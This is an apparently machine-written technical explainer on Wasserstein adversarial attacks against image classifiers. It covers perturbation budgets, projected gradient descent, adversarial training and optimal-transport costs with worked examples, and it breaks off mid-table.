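# Wasserstein adversarial attacks on image classifiers with unbalanced optimal transport

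## Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Neural networks that label ordinary photographs very accurately will often mislabel them after changes too small for a person to notice. A perturbation budget defines how large the changes may be, and most of the literature sets a small limit on how much each pixel's brightness may change. Wasserstein attacks instead treat brightness as material lying on a grid and limit how much that material is moved, counting both the amount and the distance. Balanced versions keep the total brightness fixed, while unbalanced versions also let brightness appear or vanish, with a penalty. Both keep most of the method used in pixel-by-pixel attacks but replace the step that brings an altered image back into the allowed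 set.

### The classifier, its loss and the gradient

An image classifier is a function f, with adjustable parameters θ, that takes an image x and returns a score for each possible label. It predicts the label with the highest score. The image is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, one per pixel (three per pixel in a colour image). The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the true label y. The loss is usually cross-entropy, L = −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to y. For example, the loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1.

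Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the loss L small across many labelled images. An attacker keeps θ fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, g = ∇ₓL. This gradient has one entry per pixel, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel got brighter. An attacker who has θ (a "white-box" attack) can compute g efficiently with backpropagation, which is also used to train the network.

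The attacker wants a wrong label, and the loss is only a proxy for that. Suppose a classifier chooses among ten labels. If it gives the true label probability 0.45 and another label 0.55, it is wrong and the loss is 0.80. If it gives the true label 0.2 and the other nine share the rest equally, it is right, but the loss is 1.61, twice as high. So the image with the highest loss within the perturbation budget may be correctly classified, even when the budget also allows a misclassified one. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) cites a formal result to this effect. Most attacks still maximise the loss because, unlike the error count, it has a useful gradient.

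### Threat models and budgets

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label, from targeted attacks, which aim for a specific wrong label. An untargeted attacker can raise the classifier's loss on the true label to cause a misclassification.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines a threat model as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argues that without one a claim of robustness is either unfalsifiable or trivially false. Most work on image attacks concentrates on capabilities and uses "threat model" more narrowly, to mean the set of changed images that an attacker may present for a given original x. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wanted this set to capture perceptual similarity. They used a per-pixel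 limit and named richer notions of similarity as an important direction for later research. Wasserstein budgets are one attempt at a richer notion.

A threat model of this kind needs a distance d between images and a radius ε, the perturbation budget. The allowed set is then the ball B(x, ε), which contains every image z with d(x, z) ≤ ε. Write δ = z − x for the perturbation. The two standard distances are

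- L-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest change to any single pixel;
- L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), the ordinary Euclidean length of the change.

Changing a three-pixel image x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.9) gives the perturbation (0.3, −0.4, 0). Its L-infinity norm is 0.4, from the middle pixel alone, and its L2 norm is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.

L-infinity and L2 radii are not directly comparable. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of ε can change all n values in an image by ε, which gives a perturbation of L2 length ε√n. CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes, has n = 3,072 values per image. Its common L-infinity budget is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, which allows L2 lengths of up to about 1.74.

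A perturbation budget can also be too large to be useful. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who is allowed to change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can reliably label.

### Returning to the ball

Attacks work by pushing an image in a harmful direction and then pulling it back inside the budget. Let w be the image after the push. The pull, or projection, picks the allowed image nearest to w:

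z = the point of B(x, ε) that minimises ‖w − z‖₂².

Nearness to w is Euclidean here whatever distance defines the ball. For both standard balls the answer is a one-line formula.

For L-infinity, the squared distance is a sum of one term per pixel, and the constraint applies to each pixel separately, so each pixel can be solved on its own by clipping its change to the interval from −ε to ε. For example, suppose ε = 0.1, the original image is (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and the perturbed image is w = (0.5, 0.1, 0.9). Clipping changes the perturbation from (0.3, −0.4, 0) to (0.1, −0.1, 0), which gives z = (0.3, 0.4, 0.9).

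For L2, the point of the ball nearest to w lies on the straight line from w to the centre. When ‖δ‖₂ exceeds ε, the projection therefore multiplies the whole perturbation by ε/‖δ‖₂. In the example, this factor is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the perturbation becomes (0.06, −0.08, 0) and z = (0.26, 0.42, 0.9). Unlike clipping, which reduces only the large entries, rescaling keeps the proportions of the change.

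The attacked image's pixel values must also stay within the valid brightness range. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that attacks enforce this by clipping values. This second clip cannot break an L-infinity or L2 budget, because x itself lies in the valid range and clipping can only move a pixel closer to its value in x.

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, proposed limiting each altered image by its Wasserstein distance from the original. This distance is roughly the minimum amount of brightness, weighted by how far it moves, that must be moved to turn one image into the other. Computing it requires solving an optimisation problem over all pairs of pixels, and projecting an image onto the Wasserstein ball, the set of images within the allowed distance, is harder still.

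### Projected gradient descent and its one-step relative

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack. It takes an image x with true label y, a budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps T, and runs as follows.

1. Set z = x, or set z to a random point of B(x, ε).
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at z.
3. Take a step that raises the loss: w = z + v, where v is the step of size at most α with the largest product v·g.
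4. Replace z with the projection of w onto B(x, ε).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until T rounds are complete, and return z.

The attack is called descent because it descends the negative loss, which is the same as climbing the loss. The form of v depends on the norm used to measure the step. Under the L-infinity norm, the best step is α·sign(g), which moves every pixel by α in the direction that increases the loss. Under the L2 norm, it is α·g/‖g‖₂, which moves pixels with larger gradients more. The norm of the step and the shape of the ball are separate choices, so an attacker can change the ball without changing step 3.

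The fast gradient sign method came first. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, approximated the loss near x by a straight line, L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ, and asked which δ inside the L-infinity ball raises it most. The answer is δ = ε·sign(g), so the attacked image is

z = x + ε·sign(g).

This is one step of PGD from x with α = ε. The step lands on the edge of the ball, so projection is needed only to keep brightness values in range.

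Goodfellow and colleagues also used the linear approximation to explain why tiny changes can fool a classifier. If a model's score is a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average size m, then moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn. The L-infinity norm of the perturbation stays at ε however many pixels there are, but the effect on the score grows in proportion to n. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, their method produced error rates of 99.9% in a simple linear classifier with a softmax output and 89.4% in a stronger neural network.

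A network's loss is not linear, so the gradient at x is a poor guide farther away. PGD therefore recomputes the gradient at every step. Experiments give decent evidence, though not proof, that this finds nearly the worst image in the ball. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at distinct images with very similar losses and no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but conceded that isolated images with much higher loss might exist. The experiments used L-infinity balls, so they are at most suggestive about balls of other shapes, especially where the projection is only approximate.

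### Adversarial training and adversarial accuracy

The same loop serves as a defence. Adversarial training looks for parameters θ that minimise the average, over the training data, of the worst loss in each image's ball:

minimise over θ: E[ max over z in B(x, ε) of L(f(z), y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training. In practice, for each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD on every image against the current network, then updates θ using the loss at z instead of x. Danskin's theorem justifies this update when the inner maximum is exact and the loss is smooth. Neither condition quite holds for the usual networks, and Mądry and colleagues rely on observing that the training loss falls steadily anyway.

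The choice of training attack strongly affects robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean images and fast-gradient-sign images. Mądry and colleagues later found that, at large ε, networks trained only on one-step attacks learned to classify those images but had no resistance to PGD. Multi-step training is slower because T steps require T extra gradient computations and T projections for every image on every pass through the data. The projections take almost no time for L-infinity and L2 balls, but they can take up most of the computation for a Wasserstein ball.

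Adversarial accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack; clean accuracy is the share without any attack. Adversarial accuracy depends on the attack used as well as on the network and the budget. One of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. With the budget fixed at 8/255, its adversarial accuracy was 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Accuracy fell because the later attacks were better at finding changes that made the same network fail. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* that each attack gives an upper bound on the accuracy that survives the worst allowed change. A low adversarial accuracy therefore proves that a network is weak, but a high one may only mean that the attack was poor.

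### Two meanings of "Wasserstein"

The terms "Wasserstein" and "adversarial" appear together in two literatures that share little beyond a formula. Both measure the transport cost between two arrangements of mass, but they define the mass differently.

In the image-level sense, the mass is brightness, and it moves between pixels. If all of an image's brightness is on one pixel, moving a tenth of it to a neighbouring pixel produces an image at a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 from the original (a tenth of the mass times one pixel of distance). An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can therefore make this change. The budget applies to each image separately, as with L-infinity and L2. Wong and colleagues use the Wasserstein budget in this sense, as do the unbalanced attacks that followed.

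In the distribution-level sense, the mass is probability, and it moves between whole images. A test set of 10,000 images is a distribution with 1/10,000 of the mass on each, and the attacker moves that mass to altered images. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) trained networks against such attackers, and in their experiments the transport cost was the squared L2 distance between images. No mass moves between pixels, so sliding a stroke sideways by one pixel uses as much of the budget as it would under a plain L2 budget.

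A distribution-level attacker can divide the perturbation budget unevenly across images. For example, suppose the network already misclassifies one of two test images, and the budget limits the root-mean-square change across them to 0.1. The attacker can leave the misclassified image alone and change the other by 0.14, whereas a per-image attacker can change each image by at most 0.1. If the budget instead limits the largest change across images, the distribution-level threat model reduces to the ordinary per-image one.

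Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, attacked an existing robust CIFAR-10 network under a per-image budget and under a distribution-level budget. Both attacks used a radius of 8/255, with changes to each image measured in L-infinity. Adversarial accuracy was 57.05% under the per-image budget and 42.99% under the distribution-level budget. Further training against distribution-level attacks raised the second figure to 50.53%. The two attacks also maximised different losses, so the gap between them is probably not due to the budget alone.

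A transport plan over pixels also does not show which sense a paper intends. Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2026), in *Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization*, start from a distribution-level budget and rewrite it with one pixel-to-pixel plan per image. But their plans assign the same transport cost to every move, regardless of distance, and the total reduces to the sum of the absolute pixel changes. An image-level Wasserstein attack needs a cost that varies with the distance brightness moves.

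## Pixel mass, transport plans and the cost matrix

Computer-vision researchers compared pictures by the cost of moving brightness long before anyone used the idea in an attack. Peleg, Werman and Rom (1989), in *A Unified Approach to the Change of Resolution*, needed a way to compare pictures that differ in size or number of grey levels. They imagined N pebbles on every pixel, with g white pebbles and N − g black ones on a pixel of grey level g. To turn one picture into another, they matched each pebble with one of the same colour in the target picture and moved it there. The distance between the pictures is the lowest total cost of any such matching. A matching exists only if both pictures have the same total grey level.

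Peleg and colleagues give an example of three pictures, each with three dots on a 3 by 3 grid. The first shows a straight line through the centre, the second a diagonal, and the third a straight line at right angles to the first. A pixel-by-pixel comparison puts all three equally far apart, because every pair differs in four pixels. When distance is measured by pebble moves, the diagonal is 4 from each straight line, while the two straight lines are 4√2, or about 5.7, from each other. Peleg and colleagues considered this closer to the intuitive notion of distance between pictures.

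Rubner, Tomasi and Guibas (2000), in *The Earth Mover's Distance as a Metric for Image Retrieval*, credited Peleg and colleagues with introducing to computer vision the transportation problem, the classic problem of shipping goods at the lowest total cost. They adopted the name "earth mover's distance", which Stolfi had suggested, and called the distance between individual features the "ground distance". They were searching image collections, and moved mass between colours or textures instead of between positions in the image. They summarised each picture by its main colour clusters and the share of pixels in each, so scrambling its pixels would not change this summary. Wasserstein attacks on classifiers use the paper's terms but move brightness between pixels, as Peleg and colleagues did.

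### Plans and marginals

An image has pixels numbered 1 to n, and xₐ is the brightness, or mass, of pixel a. Wong and colleagues divide each image by its total brightness so that the masses add up to 1.

A transport plan Π is an n by n table of non-negative numbers. The entry Π(a,b) is the mass that moves from pixel a to pixel b, and Π(a,a), on the diagonal, is the mass that stays at a. Row a therefore adds up to all the mass that was at a, and column b adds up to all the mass that ends up at b. These row and column sums are the plan's marginals. If the plan turns image x into image z, then

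Π1 = x and Πᵀ1 = z,

where 1 is a column of n ones and Πᵀ is Π with its rows and columns swapped.

A plan's row sums and column sums both add up to its total mass, so no plan can have marginals x and z if their totals differ. Unbalanced transport relaxes this requirement. If the totals agree, at least one plan exists. For example, when both totals are 1, the entries Π(a,b) = xₐz_b have the right row and column sums.

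The cost matrix C is another n by n table, in which C(a,b) is the price of moving one unit of mass from a to b. The cost of a plan is the sum of every amount moved times its price, and the Wasserstein distance is the lowest cost of any plan with the right marginals:

W(x, z) = min over Π ≥ 0 of Σ Π(a,b)·C(a,b), subject to Π1 = x and Πᵀ1 = z.

### A worked example

Suppose x = (0.6, 0.1, 0.3, 0) and z = (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2) are two rows of four pixels, and the cost of moving a unit of mass is the distance it travels in pixels. To turn x into z, pixels 1 and 3 must each lose 0.2, and pixels 2 and 4 must each gain 0.2. One plan moves 0.2 from pixel 1 to pixel 2 and 0.2 from pixel 3 to pixel 4.

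| From / to | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Column sum | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |

The mass on the diagonal stays put and costs nothing. The other two entries cost 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4.

Another plan sends the surplus from pixel 1 all the way to pixel 4, and the surplus from pixel 3 back to pixel 2.

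| From / to | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Column sum | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |

This plan has the same marginals, but its cost is 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. The plan with entries xₐz_b is also feasible and has an even higher cost of 1.14, because it moves mass from every bright pixel to every pixel of the target.

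No plan can cost less than 0.4. Pixel 1 starts with mass 0.6 and ends with 0.4, so at least 0.2 must cross the boundary between pixels 1 and 2. Pixels 1 to 3 together start with 1 and end with 0.8, so at least 0.2 must cross the boundary between pixels 3 and 4. Each crossing costs 1 per unit of mass, which gives the lower bound of 0.4. The neighbour-to-neighbour plan achieves this bound, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.4.

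This boundary-counting shortcut works for a single row but not for a grid. As Rubner and colleagues note, it relies on ordering the positions, and two-dimensional positions have no natural order. Finding the distance on a grid means solving a linear programme, which has a linear cost and linear constraints, in n² unknowns.

An attacker doesn't always need the exact distance. The cost of any feasible plan is an upper bound on it, so one plan with a cost of at most ε proves that z is within the budget. In the example, the neighbour-to-neighbour plan proves that z is within a budget of 0.4, even though other plans have higher costs.

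### Pricing a move

For a two-dimensional image, the price comes from a ground distance between pixel coordinates. Moving one unit of mass from pixel (i, j), in row i and column j, to pixel (k, l) costs

C = (|i − k|^p + |j − l|^p)^(1/p).

With p = 1, this is the city-block distance, the number of rows crossed plus the number of columns crossed. With p = 2, it is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance. As p approaches infinity, it approaches the larger of the row and column differences, called the chessboard distance because it equals the number of moves a king would need. Peleg and colleagues already listed all three as options.

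| Displacement (rows, columns) | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), a side neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1), a diagonal neighbour | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| (3, 4) | 7 | 5 | 4 |

The choice of p affects only moves that change both row and column. For any move, the city-block distance (p = 1) is at least the Euclidean distance (p = 2) and at most √2 times it. The same bounds hold for the cost of a whole transport plan, and so for the Wasserstein distance. An attacker with a given ε is therefore somewhat more restricted under p = 1 than under p = 2, but any perturbation allowed at radius ε under p = 2 is allowed at radius √2ε under p = 1.

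Two of the main papers misprint the cost formula. Wong and colleagues give the cost of moving mass from (i, j) to (k, l) as the square root of |i − j|² + |k − l|², which compares each pixel's row with its own column. Subramanyam's *Sinkhorn Adversarial Attack and Defense* has the same error with a general p. Under the misprinted Euclidean formula, leaving mass at row 0, column 5 would cost √50, or about 7.1, per unit, while moving mass from (3, 3) to (8, 8) would cost nothing. Most images would be at a positive distance from themselves. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020) print the correct Euclidean form in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, comparing row with row and column with column.

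The error is almost certainly only in the notation. Wong and colleagues interpret a radius of 0.1 as moving 10% of the mass by one pixel, and Subramanyam remarks that long moves have a very high transport cost. Both statements make sense only under the correct formula, not the printed one.

### Three quantities called p

The p in the ground distance is easy to confuse with the order of the Wasserstein distance, which most papers also call p. Call the order q. A distance of order q raises each ground distance d to the power q before adding up the plan, then takes the q-th root of the minimum:

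W_q(x, z) = (min over Π of Σ Π(a,b)·d(a,b)^q)^(1/q).

*Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (Hu, Salman and colleagues, 2020) treats the ground distance d and the order as separate choices, leaving d unspecified and applying the order to it.

The order determines how heavily long moves count. At order 1, moving 10% of the mass two pixels has a transport cost of 0.2, the same as moving 20% of the mass one pixel. At order 2, before taking the root, the longer move has a cost of 0.1 × 2² = 0.4 and the shorter one has a cost of 0.2 × 1² = 0.2, so an attacker with a fixed budget has a reason to keep moves short.

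"p = 1" means different things in different papers because they use p for different parameters. In an appendix, Wong and colleagues use the cost (|i − k|² + |j − l|²)^(p/2), with the indices corrected here. Their p is the order of the Wasserstein distance, and the ground distance is always Euclidean, so a displacement of (3, 4) has a cost of 5 at p = 1. Subramanyam uses p to set the ground distance instead, so the same displacement has a cost of 7 at p = 1.

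The p in an l_p norm such as L2 or L-infinity is a separate choice, since those norms ignore where the pixels are. The main experiments of Wong and colleagues combine all three choices in one attack, using a Euclidean ground distance, a Wasserstein distance of order 1 and gradient steps measured in the L-infinity norm.

Wong and colleagues also tried orders 1 to 5, using the cost above without the final root. They write in the text that higher orders seem to make the attacked images blockier, with more pixels moving larger amounts, and that the attacks need a larger radius to succeed. In the figure caption, however, they write that changing the order makes no significant difference. The attacks need a larger radius at least partly because long moves cost more at higher orders. Moving one unit of mass two rows and two columns costs 2.8 at order 1 and 181 at order 5, while moving it to a side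 neighbour costs 1 at every order. This might also explain the blockiness, since higher orders favour many short moves over a few long ones. The comparison consists of example images and the radius at which each attack succeeded, so it is weak evidence for either description.

The strength of the solver's entropic regularisation had a clearer effect in the same experiment. Entropic regularisation is an added term that spreads mass over many small moves so that the solver can find a plan quickly. When this term was too strong, it blurred the images so badly that the attack found no adversarial examples.

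### What a radius of 0.1 means

With order 1 and a total mass of 1, the cost of a plan is the average distance the mass moves, counting mass that stays put as moving zero pixels. A radius of ε = 0.1 is therefore enough to move 10% of the mass by one pixel, 5% by two pixels or 1% by ten. Wong and colleagues similarly describe ε = 0.5 as allowing half the mass to move one pixel, or less than half to move further.

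Wu and colleagues leave the image unscaled and scale the budget instead, setting it to δ = ε × (total brightness of x). If the brightness values of a digit add up to 100, then ε = 0.1 gives δ = 10, enough to move the brightness of ten fully white pixels by one pixel. Dividing both the image and the budget by 100 gives the original 0.1, so the two conventions agree. Both give bright images a larger absolute budget than dark ones. Hu and colleagues report ε multiplied by the number of pixels, so a radius of 500 on a 784-pixel MNIST digit corresponds to ε ≈ 0.64.

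A colour image has separate red, green and blue channels, and Wong et al., Hu et al. and Wu et al. all forbid transport between them. An attacker can move red light around the image but can't turn it blue, and each channel keeps its own total pixel mass.

The budgets still differ, so radii for colour images are not directly comparable between the two papers. Hu and colleagues divide each channel by its own total, compute a distance for each and add the three distances. Wu and colleagues divide the total transport cost by the brightness of the whole image. If an attacker moves 10% of the mass in every channel by one pixel, the first method gives 0.3 and the second gives 0.1. The gap can be much larger when one channel is faint. If blue holds 1% of the brightness and the attacker moves only a tenth of the blue mass by one pixel, the first method gives 0.1 and the second gives 0.001.

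### Local transport plans

Both C and Π have an entry for every pair of pixels, so their size grows with the square of the number of pixels. The sizes for one channel are as follows.

| Grid | Pixels | Entries in a full plan | Entries in a 5 by 5 local plan, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 (MNIST) | 784 | 614,656 | 19,600 |
| 32 × 32 (CIFAR-10) | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 25,600 |
| 224 × 224 (ImageNet) | 50,176 | 2,517,630,976 | 1,254,400 |

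Wu and colleagues use ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 pixels and treat all three channels as one list of 150,528 values, so the full table has about 22.7 billion entries. At four bytes each, the entries take up about 91 gigabytes, more than most graphics processors can hold.

The cost matrix is easier to handle than Π because its entries depend only on the displacement between two pixels, and a 28 by 28 grid has only 3,025 possible displacements. The entries of Π are unknowns that the solver has to find, and they have no such pattern.

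Wong and colleagues introduced local transport plans, in which mass can move only within a k by k window centred on its starting pixel. With k fixed, the work per iteration grows in proportion to the number of pixels instead of its square. Their main experiments use k = 5, so each pixel has at most 25 destinations, including itself, and every pixel uses the same 5 by 5 cost matrix. In the Euclidean version, the entries are 0 at the centre, 1 for the side neighbours, 1.41 for the diagonal neighbours and 2.83 at the corners. For CIFAR-10, the solver took about 0.02 seconds per iteration on a batch of 100 images and typically needed 30 to 40 iterations, so each projection took 0.6 to 0.8 seconds, which is fast enough for adversarial training.

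A local plan is an ordinary transport plan with most of its entries set to zero. Wu and colleagues point out that any adversarial example it produces is therefore valid under the original Wasserstein budget. The window can only weaken the attack, because it removes possible plans. If an attack with local plans fails, one with unrestricted plans might still succeed at the same ε.

The most obvious loss from restricting transport to a 5 by 5 window is large translations. A plan moves the image's centre of mass by the average displacement of its mass. Since mass can move at most two rows and two columns within the window, the centre of mass has the same limit, and no budget is large enough to shift a whole image by three pixels. Repeating the gradient steps doesn't remove this limit, because each projection computes a new plan from the original x.

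How much the window's two-pixel cap on translations matters depends on the radius ε. Shifting all of an image's mass sideways by one pixel has a transport cost of exactly 1, and by two pixels exactly 2. Wong and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 up to ε = 0.53, which is too small for even a one-pixel shift, so the cap is irrelevant there. On MNIST they went up to ε = 2, which is just enough for a two-pixel shift, so the radius and the window impose the same limit on translations.

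Subramanyam uses a full, or "global", cost matrix and gives this as the reason that his distances differ from those of Wong and colleagues and Hu and colleagues. This can't be the whole explanation, because removing the window adds possible plans, which can lower the minimum cost but not raise it, and his distances are mostly higher. For MNIST digits translated by 20%, he reports 0.497 for his own method, against 0.161 and 0.150 for the other two. His use of city-block distance between pixels could account for a factor of at most 1.41, but the gap is more than threefold. The rest must come from other differences between the methods, perhaps how each one regularises the plan or enforces its marginals.

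Wong and colleagues tested how much the window weakens their MNIST attack by running it with windows of several sizes. Sizes of 5 by 5 and larger performed about equally well, but 3 by 3 was weaker. At ε = 1.83, the 3 by 3 window left a standard classifier with 2.8% accuracy instead of zero, and the attack could not reduce the accuracy of a classifier trained for L-infinity robustness below 41%.

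The 41% floor is due to the window size, not the radius. The longest move in a 3 by 3 window is to a diagonal neighbour, at a cost of 1.41 per unit of mass, so the total cost of a plan cannot exceed 1.41, and raising ε above that does not strengthen the attack. For a 5 by 5 window the limit is 2.83, which is above the largest radius in their experiments. A 5 by 5 window therefore seems adequate for MNIST, at least with their solver. The result is harder to extend to the 224 by 224 photographs on which Wu and colleagues also use 5 by 5 windows, because the two pixels that mass can move in each direction are 7% of the width of an MNIST image but less than 1% of the width of those photographs.

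## How a Wasserstein budget differs from L-infinity and L2 budgets

L-infinity and L2 norms do not depend on where the pixels are, so two perturbations can be the same size under both norms but have very different transport costs.

### A shift and a greying

Wong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a drawing of six pixels, comparing a one-pixel shift to the right with a change that makes every pixel greyer. The difference is clearer numerically on a longer row, such as one of 28 pixels, the width of an MNIST image. If the left 14 pixels are white (brightness 1) and the right 14 are black (brightness 0), the total mass is 14.

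Shifting the white block one pixel to the right turns pixel 1 black and pixel 15 white and leaves the rest unchanged. The L-infinity norm of the change is 1 and the L2 norm is √2, or about 1.41. All 14 units of mass move one pixel, so the transport cost is 14, and dividing by the total mass gives ε = 1.

Greying the row by 0.1 lowers every white pixel to 0.9 and raises every black pixel to 0.1. The L-infinity norm is only 0.1, and the L2 norm is 0.1 × √28, or about 0.53. But the left half loses 1.4 units of mass, which must travel 14 pixels on average to reach the right half. The transport cost is 1.4 × 14 = 19.6, or ε = 1.4.

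| Change | L-infinity | L2 | Transport cost | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the white block by one pixel | 1 | 1.41 | 14 | 1 |
| Move only pixel 14's mass to pixel 15 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Grey every pixel by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 19.6 | 1.4 |

The greying is a smaller change than the full shift in both the L-infinity and L2 norms, but it has a higher transport cost. Moving only pixel 14's mass gives the same norms as the full shift, at one fourteenth of the transport cost.

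The reversal depends on the strength of the greying and the width of the row. With m white pixels followed by m black ones, a one-pixel shift takes m units of transport and greying by g takes gm², so greying takes more only if g is above 1/m. That threshold is about 0.07 for the 28-pixel row. For a six-pixel row with three white pixels it is a third, which is an obvious change. At the common L-infinity budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, greying takes more transport than the shift only if the row is at least 64 pixels wide.

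### Bounds from the total change

The L1 norm of a perturbation, ‖z − x‖₁, is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, and it limits the transport cost from both sides. Suppose x and z have the same total mass, moving a unit to a side neighbour costs 1, no move to another pixel costs less, and the longest move on the grid costs D. Then

½‖z − x‖₁ ≤ W(x, z) ≤ (D/2)‖z − x‖₁.

Let S be the total brightness that the darkened pixels lose. Because the images have equal mass, the brightened pixels gain S, so ‖z − x‖₁ = 2S.

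The lower bound follows from the pixels that darken. If pixel a darkens from xₐ to zₐ, its column in the transport plan sums to zₐ, so at most zₐ of its original mass can stay and at least xₐ − zₐ must leave. Over all the darkened pixels, at least S must leave. Each unit that leaves adds at least 1 to the transport cost, so W(x, z) ≥ S.

For the upper bound, a feasible plan is to keep the smaller of xₐ and zₐ in place at every pixel and move only the surplus S to the brightened pixels, in any pairing. Moving one unit of mass costs at most D, so this plan costs at most DS. The optimal plan therefore also costs at most DS.

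Both limits are attainable. In the 28-pixel row, moving pixel 14's mass to an adjacent pixel gives an L1 norm of 2 and a transport cost of 1, the lowest possible for that norm. Moving a single white pixel from one end of an otherwise black row to the other also gives an L1 norm of 2, but the transport cost is 27, the highest possible. On a 32 by 32 grid with Euclidean ground distance, D is 31√2, or about 44, so perturbations with the same L1 norm can differ in transport cost by a factor of up to about 44. In a colour image, the bounds hold for each channel and therefore for their sum.

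For an image of total mass M and a budget of ε, the lower bound limits the L1 change to 2εM, so a small Wasserstein ball lies inside a small L1 ball. An attacker can make large changes to a few pixels but not to every pixel, and gets the most total change by moving brightness only between neighbouring pixels.

The budget permits such sparse changes but doesn't require them, since the attacker could also change many pixels very slightly. In practice, accurate attacks seem to produce sparse changes. Wu and colleagues found that their perturbations tended to move only a few pixels. Wong and colleagues had reported perturbations that followed the shapes in the image, and attributed this to the Wasserstein metric. Wu and colleagues attributed it instead to heavy entropic regularisation, the smoothing term in the solver, and reproduced it by strengthening that term in one of their own attacks.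 This is good evidence that the shape-following comes mostly from the solver rather than the budget.

### The budgets on a CIFAR-10 image

The figures below are calculated rather than measured. They assume that the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image have a mean of 0.47, which gives a total mass of about 1,444.

At ε = 0.005, the largest radius that Wu and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, the attacker can move about 7.2 units of brightness by one pixel. This changes the image by at most 14.4 in total, counting both the pixels that lose brightness and those that gain it. At an L-infinity budget of 8/255, every value can change by 0.031, and the total change can reach about 96.

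The L2 norm of the Wasserstein perturbation depends on how concentrated the changes are. Moving seven fully white values onto fully black neighbours, plus a remainder of 0.2, gives an L2 norm of about 3.75. If each change is limited to half the brightness range, the norm falls to about 2.7. Spreading the same total change evenly over all 3,072 values changes each by 0.0047, just over one of the 255 brightness steps, and gives an L2 norm of 0.26.

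| Perturbation | Largest change | Total change (L1) | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, ε = 0.005, concentrated | 1 | 14.4 | 3.75 |
| Wasserstein, ε = 0.005, spread evenly | 0.0047 | 14.4 | 0.26 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 on every value | 0.031 | 96.4 | 1.74 |

Neither the Wasserstein ball nor the L-infinity ball contains the other, because the concentrated perturbation exceeds the L-infinity budget by a factor of 32 and the full L-infinity perturbation exceeds the Wasserstein budget by a factor of at least 6.7.

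How far a perturbation exceeds the Wasserstein budget depends on its pattern. If an attacker darkens and brightens alternate pixels by 8/255 in a chessboard pattern, about 48 units of brightness move one pixel, which requires ε = 0.033. If the attacker instead darkens the left half of the image by 8/255 and brightens the right half by the same amount, the same 48 units must move 16 pixels on average, which requires ε = 0.53. The two perturbations have identical L-infinity, L2 and L1 norms.

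The Wasserstein ball is small at only some of the radii used in the literature. Above ε = 0.033, it allows more total change than the L-infinity budget of 8/255. Wong and colleagues highlight results at ε = 0.1, where the total change can reach about 289, three times the L-infinity figure. An attacker limited to ε = 0.005 must leave most of the image nearly unchanged, while one limited to ε = 0.1 need not.

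### Measured distances for translation, rotation and blur

Hu and colleagues applied three common transformations to the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images and averaged the resulting distances. They expressed translation as a share of the image's width and Gaussian blur as the width of the blurring window in pixels.

| Transformation | MNIST, L2 | MNIST, 1-Wasserstein | CIFAR-10, L2 | CIFAR-10, 1-Wasserstein |
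|---|---|---|---|---|
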